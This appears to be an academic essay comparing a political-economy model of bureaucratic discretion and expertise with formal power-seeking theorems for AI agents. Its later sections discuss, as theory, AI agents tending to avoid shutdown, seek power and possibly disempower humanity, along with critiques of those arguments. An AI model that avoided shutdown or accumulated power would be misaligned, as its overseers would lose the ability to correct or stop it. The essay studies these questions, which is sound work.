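Take a zealot who became an expert in the first period and must now decide whether to stay. If she stays, she earns r and has the policy payoff φ¹(D2(1)). If she leaves, she earns w, but she goes on caring about the outcomes that her successor produces. That successor is a zealot with probability f and will then become an expert. Otherwise he is a slacker and acts like a novice. She therefore prefers to stay if

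φ¹(D2(1)) − φ⁰(D1) ≥ w − r + f(φ¹(D1) − φ⁰(D1)).

The left-hand side is her gain from holding the post herself, as an expert, instead of leaving it to a novice. The right-hand side combines the pay she gives up and an allowance for the chance that her successor would have been an expert anyway. Gailmard and Patty describe expert administration as a public good among zealots. If nearly every potential official is a zealot, each can take the better-paid job and leave the work to the next one.

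They read this condition as requiring the legislature to offer its experts *increased* control, but the inequality is less demanding. If experts and newcomers have the same discretion D, it becomes (1 − f)(φ¹(D) − φ⁰(D)) ≥ w − r, which holds easily when zealots are rare and the pay gap is small. A zealot may then stay simply because the alternative is a successor who doesn't know the job. The legislature must grant some discretion, but it need not give experts more than newcomers.

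The decision to learn comes earlier and has to take the later one into account. Expertise pays off at once by φ¹(D1) − φ⁰(D1). With probability p it also brings a second period in office, which is worth the difference between the two sides of the previous inequality. Adding the two and collecting terms gives the paper's inequality 5. A zealot becomes an expert, intending to stay, only if

(1 − pf)(φ¹(D1) − φ⁰(D1)) + p(r − w + φ¹(D2(1)) − φ⁰(D1)) ≥ c.

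To continue the example, suppose that one potential official in five is a zealot, that the outside job pays 0.1 more, and that D is 0.75 for newcomers and experts alike, which is also what the legislature would choose here. An expert zealot who stays has a policy payoff of −0.063. If she leaves, her expected policy payoff is −0.413, because her successor will probably be a novice. Staying therefore improves her policy payoff by 0.35 and lowers her pay by 0.1, for a net gain of 0.25. She will acquire expertise only if its cost is at most 0.4375 + 0.25p. If the cost is 0.6, she becomes an expert when p is at least 0.65 and remains a novice when her tenure is less secure.

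In general, the highest cost a zealot will bear rises with p (Proposition 1). It rises at a rate equal to the net gain from staying, 0.25 in the example, so secure tenure encourages learning only because the second period in office is worth having. This is why Gailmard and Patty say that tenure isn't enough without discretion. They also use the result to defend rules that historians have dismissed as power grabs by officials. Even if a patronage system hired the same people as a merit system, its employees would learn less because they would expect to lose their jobs sooner.

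A slacker never acquires expertise, because it doesn't change what he earns in either job and he doesn't care about outcomes (Lemma 5). He also leaves after one period for the better-paid job. Anyone still in office in the second period is therefore a zealot and an expert.

### Clerkship and politicized competence

The legislature cannot commit in advance to granting discretion. The discretion it grants must be its best choice at the time, given what it knows about the official. It also cannot punish an official for a bad first-period outcome.

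Proposition 2 describes these best choices. A known novice gets no discretion, because she can't guess the shock any better than the legislature can and would only pull the outcome towards b. A known expert gets some level of discretion Δ2. A newcomer who may or may not become an expert gets Δ1, which is no higher than Δ2 because the legislature may have hired a slacker.

Two conditions then decide what happens. Write γ¹(D) and γ⁰(D) for the *legislature's* expected payoff in one period when an expert or a novice holds discretion D. Over the two periods it can expect to employ 2 − fp newcomers and fp experts who have stayed on. It prefers this arrangement to giving no discretion at all if

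(2 − fp)(fγ¹(Δ1) + (1 − f)γ⁰(Δ1)) + fpγ¹(Δ2) ≥ 2γ⁰(0).

That is inequality 11. Inequality 12 is the zealot's condition for becoming an expert, inequality 5, with Δ1 and Δ2 in place of D1 and D2(1). By Proposition 3, the equilibrium that the legislature likes best takes one of two forms:

- **Clerkship**, if either inequality fails. The legislature grants no discretion, nobody becomes an expert, and everybody leaves after one period. Officials draw their pay and apply the standard policy, x = 0.
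- **Politicized competence**, if both hold. All zealots become experts and try to stay, no slacker does either, and the legislature accepts that its experts will steer outcomes towards b.

In the example, with c = 0.6 and perfectly secure tenure, the legislature's expected loss over the two periods is 1 under clerkship and about 0.89 under politicized competence. The improvement is modest because four out of five newcomers are slackers who use their discretion badly.

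The word "clerkship" comes from the political scientist Daniel Carpenter, and Gailmard and Patty associate the regime with patronage systems that rotated people through government jobs. Where little about a policy is uncertain, expertise has hardly any value, so a legislature loses little by employing clerks. Proposition 4 lists further conditions that produce clerkship: very insecure tenure, a population almost entirely of zealots, a very large b, government pay far below outside pay, and very costly expertise. When b is large, the legislature withdraws discretion because it dislikes what an expert would do with it. The other four conditions make learning unattractive to zealots.

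Gailmard and Patty's claim that the legislature would gain nothing from being able to commit itself in advance can't be right in every case. When inequality 11 holds and inequality 12 narrowly fails, a binding promise of somewhat wider discretion could persuade zealots to learn, and the legislature might want to make it. The 2004 draft allowed such promises and included a third kind of outcome in which the legislature makes one. The published model rules out that outcome by requiring every grant of discretion to be optimal when it is made.

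### Why can't the legislature have neutral experts?

The legislature would do best with an expert slacker. He would know the shock and, having no policy preference, would be willing to set x = −ω and deliver an outcome of exactly 0. American civil service reformers hoped for officials of this kind, and the political scientist Herbert Kaufman named the ideal "neutral competence" in 1956. Gailmard and Patty's model has no equilibrium that achieves it, even though most of the population may be slackers. Discretion is the only reward the legislature can offer, and it has no value to a person without policy preferences.

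Raising government pay across the board doesn't reward expertise. If r exceeded w, slackers would stay in office whether or not they had learned anything.

The result depends on some disagreement about policy. If b were 0, zealots would still want to become experts and would use their knowledge exactly as the legislature wished. Gailmard and Patty set this case aside as exceptional.

It also depends on the assumption about wages, which Cameron, de Figueiredo and Lewis (2016) relax in *Public Sector Personnel Economics*. In their model an agency still can't pay for performance, but it can set a managerial wage and a standard of expertise that a clerk must meet to be promoted. If outside employers don't value that expertise, the agency can choose a wage and a standard that only zealots find worth the effort, so slackers remain clerks. If outside employers do value it, slackers become experts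 too, but then leave for the higher private wage.

Two bureaus of the US Treasury illustrate the difference. The Office of Public Debt runs bond auctions, a skill few other employers want, and 4.6% of its staff left government in 2011. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency trains bank examiners, whom banks are keen to hire, and it lost 8.7%. Many of its departures came in the first ten years of service, around the time when examiners take a demanding professional exam. These figures are consistent with the model but don't test it, since two bureaus can differ in many ways. The model does show that Lemma 5 applies to only one kind of expertise, because slackers will learn skills that they can sell. But the agency still can't easily keep them as neutral experts afterward.

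### Authority and costs as incentives to learn

In Gailmard and Patty's model, the official's reward is a wider range of permitted policies. Aghion and Tirole obtain a similar effect by changing who makes the final decision. In their model, a principal and an agent each try to find out which of several projects is best. The agent succeeds with probability e and the principal with probability E, and each can raise their own probability by working harder. The agent's favourite project is worth V to him. If the principal's favourite goes ahead instead, the agent gets βV on average, where β is at most 1 and measures how well their interests match.

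If the principal has the right to decide, the agent's knowledge matters only when the principal has learned nothing, because an informed principal overrules him. An extra unit of e is then worth (1 − E)V to the agent. If the agent has the right to decide, he uses his knowledge whenever he has it. By learning, he gives up only the chance that the principal would have suggested something that suited him, so an extra unit is worth (1 − βE)V. With E = 0.5 and β = 0.4, an extra unit is worth 0.5V when the principal decides and 0.8V when the agent does. The agent therefore works harder when nobody can overrule him. The principal investigates less after handing over the decision.

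A principal can reward expertise without giving up the formal right to decide. If she has too many subordinates to check, or too little time before the decision, she will approve most proposals unread, and her subordinates know that their work will affect the decision. Aghion and Tirole conclude that some overload can be good for an organization. But they note that an agent who already knows of a safe project that suits him may learn less once he is free to choose it, unless the principal forbids that project.

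Both models leave money out of the agent's reward for learning. Gailmard and Patty's conclusion about slackers depends on this restriction. Aghion and Tirole assume for convenience that the agent doesn't respond to monetary incentives, and they show later in their paper how to drop the assumption.

An overseer can also influence learning by making some decisions more costly. Stephenson (2007), in *Bureaucratic Decision Costs and Endogenous Agency Expertise*, considers an agency that must either adopt a regulation, such as a ban on asbestos, or keep the status quo. The regulation's benefit is uncertain, with a mean of μ, and the agency can spend money on research to learn its true value. If the agency regulates, it also bears an enactment cost k set by the overseer, for example because a court demands an elaborate record of the agency's reasons.

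Stephenson proves that the agency invests most in research when the enactment cost k equals the expected benefit μ, and less the further k is from μ in either direction. At k = μ an uninformed agency would be indifferent between regulating and doing nothing, so new information is most useful to it. Suppose the benefit is uniformly distributed between −1 and 3, so μ = 1. At k = 0 an uninformed agency regulates and expects 1, while a fully informed one regulates only when the benefit is positive and expects 1.125, so information is worth 0.125. At k = 1 the uninformed agency expects 0 and the informed one 0.5, so information is worth four times as much. At k = 2 it is worth 0.125 again, because the agency now expects to do nothing.

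Red tape can therefore make an agency better informed if the agency would otherwise have regulated without much thought. An overseer sets k both to bring the agency's choices into line with its own wishes and to get the agency to do its research. Stephenson shows that the best k lies between μ and the value that would serve the first purpose alone. Even an overseer that favors regulation more than the agency does may therefore want to make regulating costly.

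The same principle explains the first property in Lemma 3. Information has value only if it might change what the agency does. An official with D = 0 cannot change anything, and an agency facing a very high or very low k would rarely want to. Stephenson's result shows that the relative attractiveness of the permitted options matters as well as their range. He also notes that researchers had only recently derived the link between discretion and expertise. In a 1995 article on the trade-off between expertise and political control, Kathleen Bawn had assumed that agencies with more discretion learn more.

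### Do officials respond this way?

If discretion rewards expertise, officials who lose influence over policy should put less effort into learning and be more inclined to leave. Mark Richardson (2019), in the *Journal of Politics*, tested both predictions with an original survey of US federal executives. Civil servants who disagreed with their politically appointed superiors about policy were more likely to see their agency as politicized. Those who saw it as politicized were more likely to leave and less likely to do things that build policy expertise.

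This study comes closest to testing the mechanism, because it covers learning as well as departures. But it links individual officials' perceptions to their own behaviour, and disaffection might lead an official both to see more decisions as political and to lose interest in the job.

*Policy Influence, Agency-Specific Expertise, and Exit in the Federal Service* (Bertelli and Lewis, 2013) found similar evidence on departures in an earlier survey of federal executives, conducted in 2007 and 2008 and then the largest of its kind. Executives were more likely to say they intended to leave when senior executives in their agency had little influence over policy. Outside job opportunities also made them more inclined to leave, except when they had invested heavily in knowledge specific to the agency, as one would expect if such knowledge loses its value when they leave.

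In *Elections, Ideology, and Turnover in the U.S. Federal Government*, Bolton, de Figueiredo and Lewis (2016) examined actual departures rather than intentions to leave. They used personnel records for 3.5 million civilian employees outside the defence departments between 1988 and 2011 to estimate each employee's chance of leaving government in a given year, allowing for age, education, local unemployment, occupation, agency and length of service. They excluded political appointees, who leave when their president does.

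The model suggests that departures in a president's first year should rise among officials who have discretion to lose, and they do. About 7.7% of the Senior Executive Service, the roughly 7,000 managers at the top of the career civil service, leave in an ordinary year. In a president's first year, the rate rises by 1.6 percentage points to 9.3%, or about 110 additional departures. Among all employees, the first-year rate was slightly lower than in other years. Mid-level managers also tended to stay, possibly because vacancies above them improved their chances of promotion.

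Bolton and colleagues then looked at agencies whose mission clashed with the president's politics, meaning those that experts rated as liberal under a Republican or conservative under a Democrat. Senior executives there were more likely to leave, mainly in the first three years of an administration. In the third year they were 1.7 percentage points more likely to leave, an increase of 22%. Employees were less likely to leave agencies whose policy area featured in the president's State of the Union address, perhaps because they had a better chance to influence policy.

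Combining the political factors, they estimate that over three years 25.9% of senior executives leave an agency that clashes with a new president and ranks low among his priorities. The figure is 19.8% for a high-priority agency without a clash or a change of president.

A new president changes both how much influence officials have and what policies they must carry out, and these data can't separate the two effects. In Gailmard and Patty's model, quitting doesn't spare a zealot from a bad policy, because she suffers from the outcome wherever she works. *Quitting in Protest* (Cameron and de Figueiredo, 2020) adds another motive for leaving, which is to avoid personally taking part in the policy. In that model, presidents who make policy centrally discourage zealots from working on their own proposals. Moderate zealots are the most likely to resign, while more extreme opponents of the president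 may stay and wait for the next one. Some departures may be involuntary. Doherty, Lewis and Limbocker point out that a new administration may push out particular executives, while others foresee a conflict and leave before it starts.

Spenkuch, Teso and Xu (2023), in *Ideology and Performance in Public Organizations*, seem to contradict the finding on departures. They matched federal personnel records from 1997 to 2019 with voter registrations to compare each official's politics with the president's, and found marked partisan cycles among political appointees but none in the civil service. The two studies conflict less than it appears, because Bolton and colleagues also found almost no effect of a new president across the whole workforce. The effect they did find was in a group of about 7,000 people, and they measured the politics of the agency rather than the person. Still, if losing influence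 drove ordinary civil servants out in large numbers, one of these data sets should have shown it. The evidence for discretion as a reward is therefore confined to the senior ranks. Most of it concerns whether officials stay, and only Richardson's survey deals directly with learning.

Tenure, the other half of Gailmard and Patty's argument, is now changing in the United States. According to the Partnership for Public Service's *The Politicization of Federal Leadership*, the career Senior Executive Service has shrunk by 30%. A new job category, Schedule Policy/Career, is also expected to remove civil service protections from tens of thousands of employees who influence policy. In the model, these changes lower p for exactly the officials who have discretion, and Proposition 1 predicts that fewer of them will find expertise worth acquiring.

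## Which parts of the two arguments are the same?

Gailmard and Patty's model addresses a different problem from Turner and colleagues' model, but the two have the same main parts. The official's discretion in the first corresponds to the robot's exits in the second, and her ideal point corresponds to its reward function.

| Role in the argument | Power-seeking theorems | Delegation model |
|---|---|---|
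| Option set | The visit distributions or lotteries within the agent's reach | For a novice, the policies from −D to D; for an expert, the rules that assign one of these policies to each shock |
| Goal | A reward function over states, or a utility function over outcomes | An ideal point b |
| Value of the best option | Optimal value, V* | Expected policy payoff, φ⁰(D) for a novice and φ¹(D) for an expert |
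| More options | An extra action or an extra lottery | A larger D |
| Average over goals | POWER | None in the paper, but easy to compute |

No theorem in either literature states this correspondence, which is inferred from the definitions, but it is quite close. An expert's rule specifies a point on the line for every shock, so it is a planning policy for a very short problem. The policy payoffs φ leave out the official's salary, just as POWER leaves out the reward of the current state.

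If there are finitely many shocks and permitted policies, the official's problem is also one of Tarsney's decision trees. The chance node comes before the choice node if the official is an expert, and after it if she is a novice.

### The best of a larger set

Both theories depend on the fact that the best option in a set is at least as good as the best option in any of its subsets. This is true because the set includes every option in its subsets.

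Turner and colleagues define the optimal value of a state as the largest total reward that any visit distribution in F(s) can give. Removing an action from the state leaves a subset of F(s), so it can't raise the optimal value for any reward function. Gailmard and Patty use the same subset argument twice in proving Lemma 3, once for expertise and once for wider discretion. The argument is also part of the inclusion result in Tarsney's paper, and he calls that part trivial.

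When one set contains the other, the inequality holds whatever the agent's goal is, so this step needs neither relabelling nor the qualifier "most". The inequality also holds for any average over goals, including one that puts all the weight on a single known goal.

Turner and colleagues usually compare two different states. Every visit distribution in F(s) begins with a visit to s, so the option sets of two different states have no members in common. One set can contain at most a copy of the other, which is why the argument needs relabelling. The delegation model doesn't need it because its intervals are nested by construction.

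Showing that extra options are sometimes strictly better takes a further assumption, which differs between the two theories. Tarsney assumes that goals vary across agents, so some agents want the extra lottery, while in Gailmard and Patty's model varying shocks lead a single official with a known ideal point to want different policies at different times.

### Expertise as a kind of power

Information can also enlarge an option set. Tarsney considers an agent that can receive some free information before choosing among n actions, each of which leads to a lottery. If the agent accepts the information, it can still take the same action whatever it learns, which gives the same lottery as declining the information and taking that action. Accepting therefore never shrinks the set of available lotteries. It may enlarge the set, because the agent can also let its action depend on what it learns.

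Tarsney links this to the statistician I. J. Good's theorem from the 1960s, which states that free information never has negative value for an agent that maximises expected utility. In Gailmard and Patty's model, the agent that ignores its information is the expert who follows a constant rule. So if power means access to a larger set of lotteries, expertise is a form of power.

A small version of the bridge problem shows how much the set can grow. The shock is −1 or 1 with equal chances, and the official chooses among three policies, −1, 0 and 1. A novice can produce three lotteries, one for each policy. If she picks 0, for example, the outcome is −1 or 1 with equal chances. An expert chooses one of the three policies after seeing the shock, so she has 3 × 3 = 9 rules, and each produces a different lottery. One of these rules always gives an outcome of 0, which no novice can guarantee, even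 by randomising.

With k permitted policies and m possible shocks, a novice has k rules and an expert has k^m. If the legislature permits only one policy (k = 1), both have one rule, however many shocks there are. This is Gailmard and Patty's result that expertise has no value to an official without discretion. It is consistent with Tarsney's result, which is only that information never removes lotteries.

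The count can overstate what an official gains, because she may have no use for some of the rules. If she only wants an outcome close to her ideal point, five of the nine rules are enough, wherever that point is. An agent with an arbitrary utility function might want any of the nine. For instance, it might like the outcomes −2 and 2 and dislike everything in between.

Expertise and discretion together can also give an official something close to absolute power in Tarsney's sense. Suppose again that ω is uniform between −1 and 1. An expert with D = 2 can guarantee any outcome y from −1 to 1, because the policy she needs, y − ω, is always within her limits. A novice can't guarantee a specific outcome even with unlimited discretion, because she can shift the range of possible outcomes but can't narrow it.

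Real expertise has a cost, c, so Good's theorem doesn't imply that an official should acquire it. After studying for a year, an official faces the same possible bridges as before, but she has also incurred c. If the cost counts as part of the outcome, none of the lotteries available to her after studying is identical to one she could have had without studying. Neither set contains the other, so the inclusion result no longer applies. She has to compare the gain in her policy payoff with c, much as Tarsney's agent has to weigh the value of a larger set against the risk of trying to get it.

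### An average over ideal points

POWER averages the optimal value over goals. We can do the same for discretion by averaging the policy payoff over ideal points, although this calculation isn't in Gailmard and Patty's paper. Let ω be uniform between −1 and 1, as in the earlier example of their model, but suppose an onlooker knows only that b is uniform between 0 and 1.

The earlier example gave the payoff of an expert with a known ideal point b:

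φ¹(D) = −(max(0, 1 + b − D)² + max(0, 1 − b − D)²)/4.

The two squared terms are mirror images, since replacing b with −b turns one into the other. Averaging their sum over b from 0 to 1 is therefore the same as integrating the left-hand term alone over b from −1 to 1. For D up to 2, the result is

average expert payoff = −(2 − D)³/12.

A novice's payoff, also from that example, is −(1 + (b − min(D, b))²)/2. Averaging it over b gives, for D up to 1,

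average novice payoff = −1/2 − (1 − D)³/6,

and −1/2 for any larger D.

| Discretion D | Average novice payoff | Average expert payoff | Gain from expertise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.667 | −0.667 | 0 |
| 0.5 | −0.521 | −0.281 | 0.240 |
| 1 | −0.500 | −0.083 | 0.417 |
| 1.5 | −0.500 | −0.010 | 0.490 |
| 2 | −0.500 | 0 | 0.500 |

Going from D = 0 to D = 1 is worth 0.58 to the average expert and 0.17 to the average novice. The first small increase above zero is worth twice as much to the expert as to the novice. An expert knows whether to move the policy up or down, so each extra unit of discretion initially reduces her loss by one unit. A novice always moves the policy towards b, which is the right direction with probability (1 + b)/2 and the wrong one otherwise, so her expected gain per unit is b, which averages 1/2.

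Each further unit of discretion, like each additional exit, adds less than the one before. Discretion beyond D = 2 adds only policies that no official in this population would choose, and these correspond to the dominated options in the theorems.

The averages combine different individual gains from the increase to D = 1. When b = 0, an expert gains 0.5 and a novice gains nothing. When b = 1, an expert gains 0.75 and a novice gains 0.5. No official loses, because the intervals are nested.

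An expert's loss depends on her goal b and the shock ω only through the difference between them. An onlooker who knows the shock but not the goal therefore does the same calculation as an official who knows her goal but hasn't yet seen the shock. For example, if either b or ω is known to be 0 and the other is uniform between −1 and 1, the average payoff for D up to 1 is −(1 − D)²/2.

This symmetry fails for a novice, who has to choose before she knows the shock. Her payoff is the maximum of an average, while an expert's is an average of maxima, which is never smaller. POWER is also an average of maxima. In the corridor example, a robot expects 3/4 if it knows the rewards at all three right-hand exits before it chooses, which is the case POWER measures, and 1/2 if it has to choose first. The economist David Kreps used an average of maxima in his 1979 theory of preference for flexibility, where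 a person chooses a menu before knowing which item on it they will want.

### Other shared assumptions

The fact about larger sets is useful only if the agent picks the best option. Both theories assume that it maximises expected utility. An agent that chooses at random can lose from having more options. If a corridor has one exit worth 0.9, adding another worth 0.1 lowers the agent's expected reward from 0.9 to 0.5. Turner and Tadepalli's theorem covers many agents that don't optimise, but it counts relabellings and doesn't show that extra options leave such agents no worse off.

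Both arguments also assume that the agent's goal stays the same. Tarsney assumes that agents are certain their utilities won't change and that they will keep maximising expected utility. In Gailmard and Patty's model, an official has the same ideal point in both periods. Without this assumption, an agent may want its future self to have fewer options. Suppose that an expert with b = 0.25 expects to adopt the views of the engineering firms she regulates, so that her ideal point will be 1. With unlimited discretion, her later self would deliver an outcome of exactly 1, a loss of 0.75 by her present standards. With no discretion, the expected loss is only 0.53, so she would prefer her later self to have none.

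Both arguments also assume that the agent correctly foresees what its choices can lead to. The agent in the theorems knows the transition probabilities, and Gailmard and Patty's official correctly predicts how the legislature will respond to her choices. The options that the agent values are therefore ones it will really have. Without this assumption, an official who mistakenly expects generous limits might spend a year studying and then have no chance to use what she has learned.

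Finally, agents in both theories value options only for the outcomes they lead to. In the theorems, a state's value comes from the rewards the agent goes on to collect. In the delegation models, a zealot cares about the outcome of policy and would be just as happy with it if somebody else had chosen the policy. No agent in either theory likes or dislikes deciding for its own sake, or minds being overruled.

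Tarsney recognises that artificial agents might have such preferences. If an agent could have an arbitrarily strong aversion to seeking power, no form of power would attract every agent, so the absolute guarantee would fail. He suggests that the weaker guarantees might survive, because an onlooker who knows nothing about an agent's basic preferences has no reason to think an aversion to power more likely than an attraction to it, and the two possibilities may balance out. He leaves a full treatment to future work. Experimental evidence suggests that, in people, attraction to power is more common than aversion.

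### Do people value options only for their use?

Fehr, Herz and Wilkening (2013), in *The Lure of Authority*, tested a version of Aghion and Tirole's model in the laboratory. Across all sessions, 504 people took part, most of them students in Zurich. In the main treatments, each principal played ten rounds with changing partners. A round worked as follows:

1. The principal and the agent saw 36 cards. One lay face up and was worth 10 points to each of them. Of the 35 face-down cards, one was the principal's favourite, one was the agent's favourite, and the rest were worth nothing.
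2. The principal either kept the right to choose the card or gave it to the agent.
3. Each player chose an effort level from 0 to 100, which was the percentage chance of learning what all the cards were. Higher effort cost more, up to 25 points.
4. The player without the decision right recommended a card, and the other player chose one.

Each player's own favourite was worth 40 points to them, and the experimenters varied how much the other player's favourite was worth to them. A principal who cared only about expected earnings should have kept control when the agent's favourite was worth 20 points to her. When it was worth 35, she should have handed control over, because the agent would work harder and she would lose little if he chose his own favourite.

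| Principal's points from agent's favourite | Agent's points from principal's favourite | Predicted delegation | Actual delegation | Principal's average earnings: kept control | Principal's average earnings: delegated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 35 | 0% | 16.3% | 18.3 | 17.6 |
| 20 | 20 | 0% | 13.9% | 19.0 | 15.0 |
| 35 | 35 | 100% | 35.5% | 19.1 | 24.9 |
| 35 | 20 | 100% | 42.7% | 18.4 | 26.6 |

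Principals responded to the incentives in the expected direction, but most kept control even when it cost them money. In the treatment with the strongest reason to delegate, principals who delegated earned about 45% more than those who didn't.

Mistaken beliefs don't explain much of this. Fehr and colleagues asked principals how hard they expected the agent to work and used the answers to calculate what delegation would have been worth to them. In that treatment, 92% of the decisions to keep control were unprofitable given the principal's beliefs, assuming that she would have chosen her effort sensibly after delegating. Assuming instead that she would have made no effort, the figure is 75%. Inexperience doesn't explain it either. In a separate treatment with 50 rounds and a larger reward for delegating, principals delegated only 56.5% of the time in the last 25 rounds.

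One reason seems to be that people dislike being overruled. When the agent has control and picks his favourite card, the principal gets the same points whether or not she has found her own favourite. But principals who had found theirs and been overruled were significantly less likely to delegate in the next round than those who had stayed uninformed. Principals also delegated more often in a control treatment where they couldn't be overruled, although delegation was less profitable there.

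Players with the decision right also put more effort into learning about the cards than would have maximised their earnings. Between 30% and 50% of players without it made no effort, even though a little effort cost almost nothing. If officials behave the same way, authority is a stronger incentive to learn than Aghion and Tirole's model implies.

These results are compatible with a taste for control, but Fehr and colleagues argue that regret explains many of them. If a principal delegates, finds her favourite card and is then overruled, she knows that keeping control would have got her that card. She can avoid this regret by not delegating or, if she has already delegated, by not looking for the card.

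A taste for control gives an agent another reason to seek options, but regret can undermine the shared argument's claim that more options never hurt. If an agent compares its result with what it might have had, an option it didn't take can make it worse off.

Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014), in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, tried to measure the value of control separately from its usefulness. They first found the point at which a person was indifferent between making a decision and leaving it to a partner. Each option amounted to a gamble over money, and the same person later priced both gambles as ordinary lotteries, with no decision right attached. Somebody who cared only about the money would have priced them equally. Most people put a higher price on the gamble from letting the partner decide, so they had been giving up money to keep the decision.

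A taste for control would matter most for the slackers in Gailmard and Patty's model, because discretion can't reward them there. If a slacker enjoyed authority for its own sake enough to make up for the lower pay and the cost of learning, he might become an expert to get it, and the legislature could have its neutral expert. The experiments don't show that such people exist, because everyone in them had money at stake in the decision.

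## What does each theory assume about the agent's goals?

The power-seeking theorems assume much less about the agent's goals than Gailmard and Patty's model does. The theorems don't specify the goal, and they treat all relabelled versions of it alike. In Gailmard and Patty's model, the legislature knows a zealot's ideal point b, that her loss equals her distance from it, and what she earns in government and could earn elsewhere. It can't tell whether a particular recruit is a zealot or a slacker, but it knows the odds.

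### What a known ideal point rules out

Suppose bridges can have five equally spaced levels of safety. If we ignore ties, an agent with an arbitrary goal could rank them in any of 120 orders. If the agent has an ideal point and cares only about distance from it, only 8 orders are possible, because the order changes only when the ideal point crosses the midpoint between two levels, and there are seven distinct midpoints.

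An official whose ideal is slightly below level 3 ranks the levels 3, 2, 4, 1, 5 from best to worst. Swapping the rewards of levels 3 and 5 gives the order 5, 2, 4, 1, 3, which makes the highest level best and the middle one worst. The theorems give this goal the same weight as the original. But 112 of the 120 relabellings, including this one, produce goals that no official in a spatial model could have.

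Gailmard and Patty base their narrower assumption on who takes government jobs. They don't expect the staff of an environmental protection office to be a random cross-section of the population, since people work there partly out of concern for the environment. They also cite research showing that US career officials, even late in the Reagan administration, were much more liberal than the Congress of the mid-2000s. Turner and colleagues want conclusions that hold without such evidence.

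### When the wider interval is worse

Gailmard and Patty's intervals all run from −D to D, so a wider one always contains a narrower one. The difference between the two theories appears when the intervals don't overlap. Suppose an official may choose any policy from −1 to 1 or from 5 to 50. She is an expert, her ideal point b is between 0 and 1, and the shock is uniform between −1 and 1.

With the first interval, she can nearly always get what she wants, and her average loss is b²/4, which is at most 0.25. With the second, the lowest permitted policy is 5, but the highest policy she could ever want is b + 1, which is at most 2. She therefore always picks 5 and loses 5 − b on average, which is at least 4. Every such official prefers the first interval, even though the second is more than 22 times as wide.

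Counting options gives the opposite answer. If there is no shock and policies must be whole numbers, the first interval offers 3 outcomes and the second offers 46. The larger set contains a relabelled copy of the smaller one, so by Tarsney's permuted inclusion an agent with a random goal is at least as likely to choose the larger set. If the agent's utilities are independent draws from one continuous distribution, the best of the 49 outcomes is in the larger set with probability 46/49, or about 94%. Turner and Tadepalli's bound gives almost the same figure. The larger set has room for 15 separate copies of the smaller one, so it is rated at least as highly as the smaller set under at least 15/16 of relabellings. But every official with an ideal point below 3 would choose the smaller set.

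The count also depends on how finely one divides the outcomes. If the first interval allows policies in steps of a hundredth and the second still allows only whole numbers, the first has 201 outcomes and is better for about 81% of random goals. The finer division makes almost no difference to an official with an ideal point, because neighbouring outcomes are worth nearly the same to her.

Inclusion is more robust. Dividing outcomes more finely may show that neither set contains the other, but it can't reverse which contains which. If the smaller set contained the larger one under the finer description, it would also contain it under the coarser one.

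A known goal also makes Tarsney's ranking complete. An official with a given b can compare any two sets of policies by calculating her expected loss under each. Tarsney's proof that no complete ranking works applies to agents whose goals are unknown. He concludes that predicting their choices can require substantial information about where their goals come from.

### Agents that don't care about outcomes

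The theories also treat indifferent agents differently. In Turner and colleagues' framework, an agent that gets the same reward in every state is a special case that poses no problem. All its policies are optimal, and relabelling the states doesn't change its goal, so it counts as a tie. Tarsney gives such agents probability zero, arguing that a system with no preference among outcomes in effect has no final goals and hardly seems to be an agent.

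In Gailmard and Patty's model, a real share of recruits are slackers, who are indifferent to policy but are still agents in the ordinary sense because they care about their pay. They count as indifferent in Tarsney's sense if outcomes describe only policy, since they then value all outcomes equally. If outcomes also include their salaries, they have a definite goal.

But this doesn't make the slacker a typical random agent. Suppose there are three policy outcomes and two salaries, so six combined outcomes. A slacker assigns a utility of 1 to the three with the higher salary and 0 to the rest. This goal has 20 relabelled versions, one for each way of choosing three outcomes out of six, including one that favors the lower salary. Tarsney's symmetry condition makes all 20 equally likely, so at most one agent in 20 can be a slacker. In Gailmard and Patty's model, slackers can make up any share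 of the population, and in the earlier example they were four recruits in five.

The difference affects what the theories predict about leaving a job. Suppose a novice is certain to keep his post if he wants it, and another novice with the same discretion would replace him if he left. If he stays, he can adopt the policy his successor would have chosen, so staying can give him the same policy as leaving, but at a lower salary. Staying may also let him choose other policies. Permuted inclusion then implies that a random agent is at least as likely to stay as to leave. But every slacker leaves, giving up discretion for higher pay. The prediction fails because it assumes that agents are at least as likely to want less money as to want more.

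Gailmard and Patty assume that a slacker in office picks the policy an uninformed zealot would pick, so that the results don't depend on the arbitrary choices of someone who doesn't care about policy. They note that any other behaviour would give expert zealots more reason to stay, since a successor might then do even worse.

### Objections to counting goals

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) examines whether the theorems support the fear that advanced AI agents will disempower humanity. That fear requires not only that power is useful for many goals, but also that many agents would pursue it to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded. For example, money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law.

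Turner and colleagues' best-known conclusion is that agents tend to avoid being switched off. Thorstad's first objection, which he calls premise shifting, is that this doesn't show that agents would try to disempower humanity. The conclusion would matter a great deal if an agent were already trying to do so, because people could not then rely on switching it off. An agent with more POWER is better placed to achieve its goals, whatever they are, and Thorstad points out that its goal might be to benefit people or save the whales.

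Turner and colleagues conjecture that patient agents will tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others, but acknowledge in the same paper that they don't yet formally understand if, when or why POWER-seeking disempowers other agents. Tarsney also leaves this question open, and shows with an example that power in his sense need not be scarce. If a group of friends ordering a pizza would all accept whatever any one of them suggested, each of them has absolute power over the toppings. Power becomes at least partly rivalrous when agents want different things and won't defer to one another. Thorstad's objection therefore identifies a gap between the theorems and the conclusion about humanity, but does not refute the theorems.

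His second objection uses an example called Dreamland, which replaces the shutdown state in Turner and colleagues' eight-state environment with a large network of states. An agent that enters the network can move freely within it but can never leave. Nothing that happens there affects anything outside, and the states might correspond to harmless internal activities like counting sheep. If the network is large enough, it contains copies of everything available on the left and on the right, so for most goals the agent does at least as well by entering Dreamland.

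With the single shutdown state, shutting down is the best choice for about 24% of goals when rewards are independent and uniform and γ = 1. If Dreamland has 96 states, entering it is best for at least 96% of goals, because only four states outside it could offer a higher reward that the agent can keep collecting.

Thorstad presents this as a dilemma. If agents would enter Dreamland, engineers could remove the danger by building one. If they wouldn't, because a sophisticated agent would see that the states in Dreamland are much alike, then the number of states isn't a good guide to behaviour. But the original argument that agents would avoid shutdown also relied on the number of states.

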